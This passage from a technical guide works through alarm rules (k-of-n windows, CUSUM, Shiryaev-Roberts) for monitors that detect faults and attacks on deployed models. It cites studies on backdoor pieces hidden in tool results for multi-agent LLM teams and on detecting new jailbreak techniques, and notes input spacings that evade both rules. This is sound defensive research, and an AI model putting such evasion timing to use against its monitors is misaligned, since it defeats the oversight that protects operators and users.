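The looser flag with the larger k halves the delay and gives slightly fewer false alarms. A strict threshold turns most moderately high scores into 0s, so the rule cannot distinguish them from ordinary scores. The looser threshold flags more of them, and the larger k compensates for the extra false positives.

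The result reverses for a strong threat. If p1 is 66.5% at the strict threshold, it is about 90% at the looser one. The mean delay is then 4.5 inferences for the looser flag with four-of-six and 3.2 for the strict flag with two-of-three, because four-of-six needs at least four inferences to raise an alarm. The best pair of threshold and rule therefore depends on the weakest threat chosen in step 4.

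TERMon does not threshold a single normal score, so these values of p1 are only illustrative. Its equivalent control is the false-positive budget α. Raising α from 1% to 7% would leave about 22 of a class's 5,000 calibration images beyond each limit instead of three, so the limits would depend less on a few unusual images. Sateesan and Dushku report no flag rates for harmful faults at other values of α, so the best setting for TERMon is not yet known.

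When the threshold changes, the designer must measure p0 again on separate healthy inputs and p1 again for each threat that matters. The old rates cannot simply be scaled, because the change depends on how the scores are distributed near the threshold. Any dependence between successive flags may also change. In TERMon, changing α also requires recalculating the thresholds and class patterns and writing them to the hardware, 5,760 bits in all.

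If the device also discards every flagged prediction, a p0 of 7% means losing about one healthy prediction in 14. It may then need a stricter threshold for discarding predictions than for the window rule.

Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) measured how much a stricter threshold can delay detection in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. In the attack they studied, compromised tools hide encrypted pieces of a program in the results they return to a team of language-model agents. A separate component assembles and runs the program after the team has finished, so any alarm before the team finishes is in time. One of their detectors scores the team's run so far at each step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

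| Score threshold | Attacks detected | Median steps left at detection | False alarms on runs without hidden pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.1% | 5 | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 94.9% | 4 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 86.0% | 3 | 0.2% |

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 missed another 9% of the attacks without visibly improving the false-alarm rate on clean runs. It reduced alarms on runs that contained hidden pieces of an attack that later failed, from 15.2% to 7.1%. Those alarms count as false only if the operator doesn't want to know about failed attacks, and this decision can affect the choice of threshold more than the false-alarm rate on clean runs does.

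Fernandez Arias and colleagues also found that a threshold can fail when the inputs change. They trained a detector on agents that used weather, news and map tools, then tested it on agents that searched a database. The detector still gave most successful attacks higher scores than safe runs, with an AUROC of 0.864, but the old threshold no longer suited those scores, so its detections were useless. A camera moved to a new site therefore needs new measurements of p0 and p1, even if the threshold stays the same.

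### Reset policies

Sateesan and Dushku say that a deployment needs an explicit policy for resetting the rule after an alarm, but they leave the choice of policy open. The policy changes the number of alarms only moderately on healthy data, but during a real fault the operator can receive one message or more than a thousand, depending on the policy. The table uses a two-of-three rule at 30 inferences a second because that rule's frequent false alarms make the differences between policies easy to see.

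| Policy | False alarms a day | Alarms in one minute of the weakest harmful fault |
|---|---|---|
| No reset, every window that satisfies the rule counts | 819 | 1,329 |
| No reset, only a new rise to k flags counts | 539 | 179 |
| Clear the register after each alarm | 536 | 563 |
| Mute for one minute, then start with an empty register | 391 | 1 |
| Latch until someone inspects the device, which takes ten minutes | 114 | 1 |

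*Clearing the register* means that each alarm needs k new flags. This suits a device that reloads its own weights. With four-of-six, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 inferences after a reload is about one in 90,000, so a second alarm in that period suggests that the stored copy of the weights is also damaged or that the fault is in the sensor. The device should then call for help, since it could otherwise reload the same weights indefinitely.

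*Muting* means ignoring further alarms for a fixed period. It prevents a flood of messages but leaves the device unprotected in the meantime. In the table's example, the monitor is muted for 27% of a day without faults. A fault that begins during a mute goes undetected for another 30 seconds on average, well past the machine's 0.8-second deadline. With the seven-of-24 rule, false alarms are so rare that a one-minute mute would have almost no effect on detection.

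*Latching* keeps the alarm on until someone clears it. This policy has the fewest false alarms in the table, mainly because the device spends 79% of the day waiting for an inspector. Latching is still the natural choice for the machine, which has already stopped and should not restart just because a few clear frames have pushed the flags out of the register. On the satellite, a latch could leave the instrument idle until the next radio contact, so it may be better to reload automatically and then clear the register.

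The choice also affects the calculation in step 2. With a latch or a mute, each cycle is the wait for a false alarm plus the time during which the monitor cannot raise another. The number of false alarms per day is the length of a day divided by the length of a cycle. An operator should not accept a sensitive rule merely because long inspections keep this number low.

### Starting with a part-filled window

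A monitor that has just started has fewer than n flags to count. There are several ways to handle the empty places:

- **Fill them with 0s.** This adds no false alarms, and the detection delays calculated from an empty register apply directly.
- **Hold back the alarm until the window is full.** With four-of-six, a fault that causes a flag on every inference then raises an alarm at the sixth inference, two later than necessary. The false alarms this avoids are already rarer than usual.
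- **Lower k in proportion to the inferences seen so far.** If a single flag on the first inference is enough, about 1% of healthy starts produce a false alarm.
- **Fill them with 1s.** The alarm is on from the start, and a healthy four-of-six monitor normally turns it off after three clear inferences. This suits a machine that must not move until the monitor has some evidence that the model is working.

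For most devices, filling the register with 0s is the simplest choice, but it can fail on a sensor that sleeps between short bursts of work. If the sensor wakes for five inferences and then loses its register, a four-of-six rule never has a full window. The rule detects the weakest harmful fault in only 46% of bursts, and it never raises an alarm for a threat that causes three flags in every burst. Saving the last five flags before each sleep solves the problem, provided the sensor clears them after a repair.

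## Testing the rule on recorded runs when flags are not independent

The false-alarm rates calculated for TERMon assume independent flags, but a camera at 30 frames a second shows nearly the same picture in successive frames. If low sun or steam pushes one feature just outside its range, that feature will probably still be outside it in the next frame. A single unusual but legitimate scene can then satisfy a two-of-three rule within a tenth of a second. Sateesan and Dushku recommend that anyone choosing a rule for a deployment evaluate it on ordered clean traces, which are recordings of healthy inferences in the order they occurred.

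Other video systems make errors that last for many frames. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, note that clouds, steam and grey surfaces, which can all stay in view for some time, can set off a fire detector. They cut the false-alarm rate for fire and smoke from 52% to 4% by combining confirmation over several frames with other filters, so counting frames does not explain the whole improvement. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a false obstacle that an object tracker placed about 25 metres ahead of a car for 39 frames, or 19 seconds. A short window would not have filtered it out. Neither system monitors the health of a model, so how TERMon's flags cluster still has to be measured.

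### Bursts at an unchanged flag rate

Suppose p0 stays at 1.03%, but the detector flags 30% of the healthy inferences that follow a flag. Let r be this 30% and s the chance of a flag after a clear inference. The overall rate can stay the same only if s is lower than p0:

s = p0(1 − r)/(1 − p0) = 0.0103 × 0.7/0.9897 = 0.007285.

This is a Markov chain with two states, flagged and clear. The same four strings satisfy a two-of-three rule, but their probabilities change.

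| Flags | Calculation | With clustering | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 | 0.0103 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.002163 | 0.000105 |
| 0 1 1 | 0.9897 × 0.007285 × 0.3 | 0.002163 | 0.000105 |
| 1 0 1 | 0.0103 × 0.7 × 0.007285 | 0.000053 | 0.000105 |
| 1 1 1 | 0.0103 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.000927 | 0.000001 |

The window probability rises about 17-fold, from 0.032% to 0.53%. Almost all of the increase comes from adjacent flags, while the pattern with a gap becomes rarer.

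To find the mean time to false alarm, the three-state chain for two-of-three needs only new flag probabilities: r in the Fresh state and s in the other two. The solution is

E(Quiet) = (1/s + 2 − r)/(1 − (1 − r)(1 − s)) = 455 inferences.

With independent flags the mean was 4,834 inferences, so the mean wait for a false alarm is now 10.6 times shorter. The factor is smaller than 17 because alarm windows come in groups of 2.4 on average instead of 1.5. At 30 inferences a second, the first false alarm arrives after about 15 seconds on average instead of 2.7 minutes. Dafnis and Philippou (2010), in *On Waiting Time Distributions for the Occurrence of Patterns*, derived the full distribution of this waiting time for any window with k = 2, and their formula gives the same mean.

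The four-of-six rule is affected far more. Its 20-state chain needs no extra states, because each state already records whether the latest inference had a flag. The mean time to false alarm falls from 9.2 million inferences to about 4,700, or from 3.55 days to 2.6 minutes. That is slightly worse than two-of-three with independent flags. The drop is this large because each additional false positive has a 30% chance within a burst, rather than the 1% chance it has when flags are independent. *Gambling Teams and Waiting Times for Patterns in Two-State Markov Chains*, by Glaz, Kulldorff and colleagues, gives general formulas for the expected wait under other rules.

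Published results for longer windows show a similar loss. *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM* (Mousavi and Reynolds, 2008) studies a control chart that inspects separate blocks of 100 items and signals if at least five are defective. With a defect rate of 1%, the mean time to a false signal is 29,135 items if defects are independent. It drops to 3,763 if 30.7% of defects are immediately followed by another. It drops to 16,957 if only 6% are, so mild clustering is worth checking for.

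Bursts of consecutive flags average 1/(1 − r) flags, which is only 1.4 in this example. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) uses the same relation in reverse, setting r = 1 − 1/b for a mean burst of b frames, to simulate vehicles that disappear from a car's data for several frames. The table includes a mean burst of 39 frames, the length of the false obstacle, with p0 still at 1.03%.

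| Mean burst | Chance of a flag after a flag | Mean time to false alarm, two-of-three | Mean time to false alarm, four-of-six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (independent) | 1.03% | 4,834 | 9.2 million |
| 1.4 | 30% | 455 | 4,700 |
| 39 | 97.4% | 3,850 | 4,050 |

At a fixed p0, longer bursts are rarer, so two-of-three raises fewer false alarms with bursts averaging 39 than with bursts averaging 1.4. But almost every long burst also triggers four-of-six, so the choice between the two rules hardly matters when bursts are long.

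### Faults that cause flags only in some scenes

Dependence also affects detection. A corrupted weight may produce extreme activations for some images and ordinary ones for others, and TERMon applies different ranges to each predicted class, so the flag rate could vary with the scene. Sateesan and Dushku's rates are averages over a mixed set of photographs, so a rate of 66.5% could mean that every scene produces flags about two thirds of the time, or that about two thirds of scenes always produce them and the rest never do.

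If scenes in the second case last ten seconds (300 inferences) and follow each other at random, the delay depends on the scene in which the fault begins. If that scene produces flags, two-of-three raises an alarm after two inferences. Otherwise, the alarm can't come until the scene changes, and the next scene may not produce flags either. Ignoring false positives, the mean delay is about 103 inferences, or 3.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 inferences for independent flags at the same average rate.

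For the machine that must stop within 24 inferences, the probability of an alarm in time is 68%. The seven-of-24 rule gives 67%, although with independent flags it missed only one fault in 26,000. When the first 24 inferences contain no flags, no choice of k and n can raise the alarm in time. The designer would need a feature that responds to the fault in the remaining scenes, or a separate check on the stored weights.

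### Replaying the rule on ordered traces

A recording from the actual device can replace these assumptions with measurements. The test has five steps:

1. Record healthy inferences in order and without gaps, in the lighting, weather and scenes where the device will work. Store the features as well as the flags, so that other thresholds can be tried later. For TERMon, eight 16-bit features and a one-byte class label take 17 bytes per inference, or 44 megabytes a day at 30 inferences a second.
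2. Calculate the fraction of flags that are followed by another flag, and compare it with p0.
3. Feed the recorded flags through the alarm rule, using the start-up and reset policies of the real device.
4. Count alarm episodes, treating an unbroken stretch of alarm as one.
5. Put an interval on the episode rate by resampling whole blocks of the recording.

Clustering as strong as in the example is easy to see in step 2. A recording of 148,000 inferences, about 82 minutes at 30 a second, contains about 1,520 flags. About 16 of them would directly follow another flag if flags were independent, compared with about 457 when r = 30%.

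The designer should also check how often flags recur more than one inference later. In the two-state chain, the chance of a flag falls from 30% one inference after a flag to 9.5% after two, 3.5% after three, 1.8% after four and 1.2% after five. If the chance in the recorded runs falls much more slowly, scenes are producing longer bursts of flags than the chain predicts.

*Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (2025) gives a formal test based on the largest number of flags in any window, given the total number in the recording. If flags are independent and p0 is constant, every arrangement of that total is equally likely, so the test can be run without knowing p0. Shuffling the flags thousands of times and counting how often the shuffled maximum is at least as large as the real one gives much the same answer. A small proportion indicates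 that the flags cluster, but it cannot distinguish bursts from a slow change in p0.

Step 4 counts episodes because, as *From Frames to Events* (2026) points out, surveillance operators respond to incidents, not frames. A detector that flickers on and off can score well frame by frame and still raise many false alarms. An alarm that drops out for one inference and returns may count as two episodes under the definition in step 4, even though a technician would make only one visit. The designer should therefore decide how long a gap must be to separate two episodes before looking at the results.

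The interval in step 5 needs blocks that are longer than any burst, such as hours or complete journeys. Suppose ten one-hour blocks contain 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 9, 0, 1, 0 and 1 alarm episodes, 12 in all. The program draws ten blocks at random, allowing repeats, adds up their episodes and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the totals run from 1 to 30. A standard Poisson interval, which assumes independent episodes, would run from 6 to 21. The block interval is wider because nine of the 12 episodes came from a single hour, and ten hours are too few to tell how common such an hour is. Resampling individual inferences would break up the bursts and understate this uncertainty.

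Replay can also measure detection delay. The designer runs a corrupted model on the same ordered inputs, starts the fault at many points and records the time to each alarm. Starting points spread over the whole recording will include scenes in which the fault causes few flags.

### How much recording a rare alarm needs

If a replay produces no alarms, resampling its blocks also produces none and the confidence interval shrinks to zero, so a different calculation is needed. If a recording of that length would contain λ independent false-alarm episodes on average, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% at λ = 3.0. The recording must therefore last three target intervals without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that false alarms are no more frequent than one per target interval.

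| Target | Recording needed with no alarms |
|---|---|
| Four-of-six on the camera, 9.2 million inferences | 27.6 million inferences, or 10.6 days |
| Machine, one false stop in 30 days | 90 days |
| Satellite, one false restoration in five years | 15 years |

The recording has to last 4.7 target intervals if it contains one alarm and 6.3 if it contains two. A rule that only just meets its target will usually fail this test. Even the seven-of-24 rule, whose calculated mean of 86 days between false stops is well above the required 30, has only a 35% chance of getting through 90 days without a false stop. To pass three times out of four, a rule needs a true mean about ten times the target.

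Thirty cameras could record 90 camera-days in three days. But they would all record the same three days of weather, and summer recordings provide no evidence about winter fog. If one kind of scene causes most of the alarms, the number of times that scene appeared matters more than the number of frames.

### Remedies and their costs

Correcting for positive correlation usually slows detection. *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) reports that, in simulations of continuous measurements, adjusting the settings for positive correlation increased the delay significantly. The added delay for a k-of-n monitor depends on how long its bursts of flags last.

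The simplest correction is to apply the alarm rule to only every m-th inference. In the 30% example, flags five inferences apart are nearly independent. A four-of-six rule that uses every fifth inference averages one false alarm per 33 million camera frames, or 12.6 days, instead of one per 4,700 frames. If flags under the fault are independent, the mean delay for the weakest harmful fault rises from 6.7 to about 32 inferences, which is too long for the machine with a 24-inference deadline. With mean bursts of 39 frames, the spacing would have to exceed 200 frames for flags to be similarly independent.

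A longer window with a larger k can work better because it uses every inference. In the 30% example, no rule with k of 10 or less can restore a mean of 9.2 million inferences between false alarms, because even ten flags in a row occur once per 7 million inferences. A 12-of-24 rule averages one false alarm per 19 million inferences. It detects the weakest harmful fault after about 18 inferences on average and meets the 24-inference deadline 97% of the time, again if flags under the fault are independent.

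The twelve-of-24 rule is poor at detecting weak threats. The steady stream of house-number photographs would satisfy it in fewer than one full window in 40,000. The rule also fails to control false alarms when bursts are longer than the window. With a mean burst length of 39, it still raises a false alarm about every 5,000 inferences.

Results from a learned monitor for 3D object detection also suggest that more frames may add little. In *TRIM* (2026), the false-alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of errors fell only from 0.826 with one frame to 0.774 with eight. Eight independent observations of the same error should lower the rate much more, so successive frames probably contain much of the same information, although the monitor's design could also limit the gain.

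A third remedy is to fit a Markov model to the flags, which requires measuring only p0 and r. The designer can use the model to recalculate the false-alarm rate of any k-of-n rule, as in the 30% example, or build it into the alarm rule. Mousavi and Reynolds built it into a chart that keeps a running score. When their chart is designed for a correlation of 0.2 and a rise in the defect rate from 1% to 4%, the first flag of a burst adds 1.39 to the score and each later flag adds only 0.11.

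At equal false-alarm rates, this chart took an average of 211 observations to detect a rise to 4%, compared with 268 for a chart that gave every flag the same weight. But it took about 15 observations, compared with 8, to detect a rise to 70%, which is close to the flag rate of TERMon's weakest harmful fault. It was slower there because it discounts repeated flags even when a severe fault is causing them.

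The fitted numbers may also change after deployment. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) uses Markov chains to model objects that a vehicle's perception system intermittently misses. It warns that the transition rates may vary with weather, traffic and lighting. A designer should fit a separate model for each set of conditions and check the rule against the worst of them.

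Some results for control charts with dependent data do not cover clustered flags. In *A Binary Control Chart to Detect Small Jumps*, Rafajłowicz and Steland (2010) count yes-or-no results in a moving window and prove a result for dependent observations, provided that the expected value of the next observation is the same whatever came before. Flags with a constant p0 meet this condition only if they are independent.

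The last remedy is to set the rule directly from replayed traces, without modeling the bursts. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for robots, using recordings of successful runs to set a threshold for each moment of a run. The method, conformal prediction, keeps the probability of any false alarm during a new successful run at or below a chosen α. The runs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but the scores within a run can depend on each other in any way.

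The same idea can set k for a fixed n. For each of C healthy runs, the designer finds the largest number of flags in any window, then sorts these C numbers from smallest to largest. k is one more than the number in position ⌈(1 − α)(C + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, k is one more than the 95th number. If a new healthy run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

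This guarantee needs at least 19 runs for α = 5% and 99 for α = 1%, so a limit of one false alarm in thousands of runs would require thousands of recorded runs. If the resulting k is larger than n, no rule with that window meets the limit. The designer also has to fix n and the flag threshold before examining these runs. If the designer instead tries many combinations and keeps the one with the fewest false alarms, that rule may suit only these runs, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

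## When a rule that keeps more evidence does better

A k-of-n rule discards every flag older than n inferences, as well as how far each inference lay outside its normal range. For example, a two-of-three rule never raises an alarm on the string 1001001, although only about one in 27,000 stretches of seven healthy inferences would have three flags.

### A running score

The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, replaces the window with a single number that starts at 0. After each inference it goes through three steps:

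1. Add log(p1/p0) if the inference has a flag, or log((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) if it is clear.
2. If the result is below 0, set it to 0.
3. Raise the alarm if the score has reached a threshold.

Each step is the logarithm of the verdict's probability with the threat divided by its probability without it. With natural logarithms, p0 = 0.0103 and p1 = 0.665, a flag adds 4.17 and an unflagged inference subtracts 1.08. With a threshold of 7, the score runs as follows.

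| Inference | Flag | CUSUM score | Flags in the last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.17 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.08 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.17 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.09 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 4.00 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 8.17 (alarm) | 1 |

An attacker who sends an adversarial input at every third inference can therefore evade the two-of-three rule, but the CUSUM raises an alarm at the third attempt if the detector flags each one. Sending one at every fifth inference evades both rules, because four clear inferences bring a score of 4.17 back to 0.

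The floor at 0 keeps a long healthy period from delaying detection. Without it, the score would fall by an average of 1.03 per healthy inference, reaching about −111,000 after an hour at 30 inferences a second. The weakest harmful fault raises the score by an average of 2.41 per inference, so the score would then take about 26 minutes to return to 0.

### A CUSUM as a set of windows

Dividing both steps by 1.08 gives +3.85 and −1, which a device can round to +4 and −1. The CUSUM score is the largest total over any stretch of inferences ending now, or 0 if every total is negative. A stretch of m inferences with f flags has a total of 4f − (m − f), or 5f − m. With a threshold of 7, two flags in a stretch of three are enough to raise the alarm, as are three in a stretch of eight or four in a stretch of 13. The CUSUM therefore applies a two-of-three rule, a three-of-eight rule, a four-of-13 rule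 and so on, all at once, while storing only one number.

With a threshold of 14, the set starts with four-of-six, five-of-eleven and six-of-sixteen. The table compares both CUSUMs with the window rules they contain. The rules in the last two rows are designed for the steady stream of house-number photographs (p1 = 13.6%), for which the rounded steps are +19 and −1. All figures assume independent flags and a start from an empty register or a score of 0. The figures for the last two rules are approximate.

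| Rule | Mean time to false alarm | Delay, p1 = 66.5% | Delay, p1 = 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-of-three | 4,834 | 3.2 | 36 |
| CUSUM +4/−1, alarm at 7 | 4,765 | 3.2 | 34 |
| Four-of-six | 9.2 million | 6.7 | 488 |
| CUSUM +4/−1, alarm at 14 | 8.2 million | 6.4 | 208 |
| Seven-of-50 | 10 million | 10.5 | 62 |
| CUSUM +19/−1, alarm at 96 | 10 million | 9.0 | 56 |

For the weakest harmful fault, the CUSUM hardly improves on a short window. It detects the fault a third of an inference sooner than four-of-six, or about a hundredth of a second on the camera, and raises slightly more false alarms. The fault produces flags often enough to fill a short window quickly, so older flags add little.

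The difference is much larger for the weak threat. The +4/−1 CUSUM detects the house-number stream in less than half the time four-of-six takes, even though the CUSUM's steps were chosen for a much stronger threat. Most of the extra detections come from five or more flags spread over a stretch too long for four-of-six to count.

A well-chosen window removes most of this advantage. Seven-of-50 detects the house-number stream only about six inferences later than the CUSUM designed for it. Choosing a window too short for the threat therefore adds far more delay than using a well-chosen window instead of a CUSUM. A designer who expects both strong and weak threats benefits more from a CUSUM, because it covers many window lengths.

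### What the optimality result guarantees

The CUSUM is the best possible rule under a definition of delay that Gary Lorden proposed in 1971. He took the average delay for the worst combination of the threat's starting time and the observations before it. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes this as the longest average delay that a rule guarantees, whatever the data before the change. For the rules in the table, the worst case has no recent flags before the threat starts, so the delays there are already worst-case figures in this sense.

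The task is to minimise this delay among all rules whose mean time to false alarm is at least some number γ. Lorden showed that the CUSUM does this approximately, with an error that becomes negligible relative to the delay as γ grows. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) calls this the first result of its kind for this worst-case problem. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that the CUSUM is exactly optimal.

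Several conditions limit what this means for a monitor:

- The observations are independent, with one distribution before the change and another after it.
- The designer knows both distributions, which for flags means knowing p0 and p1.
- The threat, once it has begun, lasts until the alarm.
- The threshold gives a mean time to false alarm of exactly γ. With whole-number steps, only some values of γ are possible.
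- The competing rules see the same data. A CUSUM of flags is optimal among rules that use flags, but a rule that uses the underlying scores can be faster.

According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that a CUSUM remains approximately optimal for dependent data under certain regularity conditions. Its steps must then use the probability of each observation given the earlier ones, so the designer needs a model of how flags cluster. The plain +4/−1 score does not account for clustering. It raises an alarm whenever four-of-six does, so in the stream where 30% of flags are followed by another flag, its mean time to false alarm is at most the 4,700 inferences of four-of-six.

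The condition on p1 is harder to meet, because different faults produce different flag rates. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) describes a test designed for the least favourable distribution among those considered possible. For flags, that is the lowest flag rate that still requires action, which the designer already needs to choose k and n. Other methods estimate the unknown distribution from the data as they arrive, which takes more computation.

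The CUSUM can still work with a wrong p1, but p1 sets the break-even flag rate, above which the score tends to rise. With steps of +4 and −1, that rate is one flag in five. The house-number stream is below it, so its score falls on average and an alarm needs a chance cluster of flags. With steps of +19 and −1, the break-even rate is one in twenty, and the same stream's score rises steadily.

The lower break-even rate makes false alarms more likely when the healthy flag rate rises. If fog raised that rate to 7% for an hour, the +19/−1 CUSUM would trigger an alarm after roughly 200 inferences, or seven seconds on the camera. Four-of-six would take about three minutes on average. Seven-of-50 would also trigger an alarm within a few hundred inferences, so the problem comes from tuning a rule to weak threats, not from using a CUSUM.

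### Keeping the strength of each flag

A flag records that an inference was abnormal, but not by how much. Lorden's theory gives a way to measure this loss. As *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) states the result, the shortest possible delay for large γ is approximately

log γ / D,

where D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the distributions after and before the change. For a CUSUM, D is the average amount that the unrounded score gains per inference while the threat is active, ignoring the floor at 0.

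In the earlier example, a detector has one normally distributed score, which a threat shifts upwards without changing its spread. A shift of 1.22 standard deviations raises the flag rate from 1.03% to 13.6%. A CUSUM of the scores then gains 0.74 per inference, while a CUSUM of the flags gains 0.23. The flags therefore carry about a third of the evidence, and detecting the threat from them takes about three times as long.

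For a shift large enough to cause flags 66.5% of the time, the flags gain 2.41 per inference out of an available 3.76, so they retain nearly two thirds of the evidence. For the weak threat, loosening the flag threshold recovers part of the loss, though it also changes the best k. With p0 at 7% and p1 at 40%, the flags gain 0.43 per inference.

An intermediate option is to add up the scores in a fixed window. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) studies this method for industrial control systems. A filter predicts each sensor reading, and the detector divides the prediction error by its normal spread and squares the result. It then adds the last ℓ squares and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. This is the ordinary single-reading test when ℓ is one, and it behaves somewhat like a CUSUM that never resets when ℓ is large.

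The sum is also easy to calibrate. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the sum over ℓ readings from p sensors follows a chi-squared distribution with pℓ degrees of freedom, so the threshold can be read from a standard table. This threshold sets the share of healthy windows that exceed it, but not the mean time to false alarm.

With the normal score, a windowed sum detects both threats more often than a count with the same false alarm probability. If the threshold for a sum of six scores is set so that a healthy window raises an alarm with probability 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, as under four-of-six, a full window raises an alarm on the weak threat 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.41% for four-of-six. For the stronger threat, the figures are 95% and 68%.

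Counting flags does have an advantage when scores contain extreme values. The six-score sum has a threshold of 12.5 standard deviations, and a single extreme score could reach that alone. Under the four-of-six rule, each inference contributes at most one flag, however extreme its score. A designer can get some of the benefit of both rules by capping each score before adding it.

The count of flags is the simplest windowed sum. If the CUSUM's steps are added over exactly the last n inferences, with no floor, the total depends only on the number of flags, so a threshold on the total is equivalent to a threshold k on the count. Sokolov and colleagues call such a sum a finite moving average and derive it from the same maximum-likelihood principle as the CUSUM, but with a different assumption about how long the change lasts. A fixed window can therefore suit a threat that is brief or must be caught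 by a deadline.

### Persist-3 and a detector with a longer memory

Qian and colleagues compared a short window with a cumulative detector on streams of jailbreak prompts. The streams contain only attacks, so "healthy" means the prompts come from a technique the defender already knows, and the threat is a switch to a new one.

Their window detector, Persist-3, processes each prompt as follows:

1. It reads the victim model's internal representation of the prompt and measures how far this lies from the centre of each known technique.
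2. For each known technique, it computes a p-value, which is roughly the share of that technique's calibration prompts that lie at least as far out. A small p-value is evidence against the technique.
3. It averages −log p over the last ten prompts, separately for each technique.
4. It takes the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the known technique that best explains the window.
5. It raises an alarm when this lowest average has been at or above a threshold three times in a row.

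Three successive windows of ten cover 12 prompts, so the decision depends on the last 12. Unlike a count of flags, the averages take into account how strong the evidence is.

The cumulative alternative is based on the *Shiryaev–Roberts* rule, a close relative of the CUSUM. For flags, it updates a number R, which starts at 0, by

new R = (1 + old R) × (probability of the verdict with the threat / probability without it).

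With TERMon's rates, the ratio is 64.6 for a flag and 0.338 for a clear inference, and on the string 1001001, R reaches about 4,300 at the seventh inference. A CUSUM uses only the most likely starting time of the threat, while R adds up the evidence for all possible starting times. During healthy operation the average ratio is 1, so the expected value of R grows by 1 at each inference. The mean time to false alarm, counted in inferences, is therefore at least the alarm threshold. According to *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection*, this rule is approximately optimal under a criterion that Moshe Pollak proposed in 1985.

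Nobody knows the distribution of prompts from an unseen technique, so Qian and colleagues could not compute the ratio. They replaced it with a factor that is above 1 when the largest p-value across the known techniques is below one half, and below 1 otherwise. Their main version, SR-DKW, first raises each p-value by a margin to allow for limited calibration data.

The experiment covered 330 configurations of two prompt collections, four language models, eleven attack sources and five random seeds. Each configuration treated one source as new and calibrated the detectors only on data from other sources. Each test stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the new source at prompt 501. Each detector's threshold had to limit alarms to at most 1% of validation streams from a single known source and at most 5% of validation streams that switched between two known sources.

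| Detector | New sources detected | Alarms on switches between known sources |
|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 45.8% | 0.6% |
| SR-DKW, full history | 64.8% | 0.3% |
| SR-DKW, last ten prompts | 37.7% | 0.3% |

Neither Persist-3 nor full-history SR-DKW raised a false alarm in 1,835 stationary streams, each of which stayed with one known source throughout. The 95% interval for the detection rate is 33.5% to 62.7% for Persist-3 and 49.0% to 79.3% for full-history SR-DKW. The intervals overlap because some attack sources are much easier to detect than others, and eleven sources are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

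Persist-3 and SR-DKW also combine the known sources differently, so memory may not explain the whole difference between them. Restricting SR-DKW to ten prompts isolates the effect of memory better, and it cut detection from 64.8% to 37.7%. The same restriction cut detection from 72.0% to 54.5% for a variant without the safety margin, although that variant raised eight false alarms in the 1,835 streams when it used its full history. If the detector discards evidence after ten prompts, weak evidence that would have added up over hundreds of prompts never reaches the threshold.

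Both detectors did poorly on new techniques that resembled a known one. Across the eleven sources, Persist-3's detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with how far the average evidence against the nearest known source exceeded the threshold. Such a technique is equivalent to a fault whose p1 is barely above p0.

Qian and colleagues also replayed stored attacks to see what the detectors added to guardrails that judge one prompt at a time. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream. One guardrail blocked 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding Persist-3 raised this to 47.1%, and adding SR-DKW raised it to 49.7%. Extra alarms can only increase blocking in this setup, so the gain has to be weighed against the extra prompts escalated. In streams with a new source, these were 8.0% of prompts for Persist-3 and 10.9% for SR-DKW. The replay also assumes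 that escalation always prevents the harmful answer.

### Why requiring more crossings can raise detection

Qian and colleagues varied the number of successive crossings that Persist-3 requires to raise an alarm. They used shorter streams, with 40 prompts from each source, so the results are not comparable with those of the main experiment. For each setting, they chose a new threshold under the same limits on false alarms.

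| Successive crossings required | New sources detected | Mean delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 7.8 prompts |
| 2 | 42.8% | 8.6 prompts |
| 3 | 46.7% | 8.9 prompts |
| 4 | 52.1% | 10.0 prompts |

At a fixed threshold, requiring more crossings can only reduce the number of alarms, so the gain in detection comes from lowering the threshold. Known sources mostly cause isolated crossings. If a single crossing raises the alarm, the threshold has to be high enough to exclude nearly all of them. If isolated crossings don't raise the alarm, the threshold can be lower. It fell from 2.54 with two required crossings to 2.23 with four. A new source tends to keep the average above this lower threshold for several prompts in a row, so it still produces enough crossings to raise the alarm. For the same reason, a looser flag with a larger k can outperform a stricter flag with a smaller k.

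The gain depends on how the single-crossing threshold is set. In a separate comparison with a limit of 5% on both kinds of false alarm, a single crossing detected 37.6% of new sources and Persist-3 detected 46.6%, a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 26. Qian and colleagues fixed the number of crossings at three before these tests and do not claim that three is the best choice.

### What a short memory protects against

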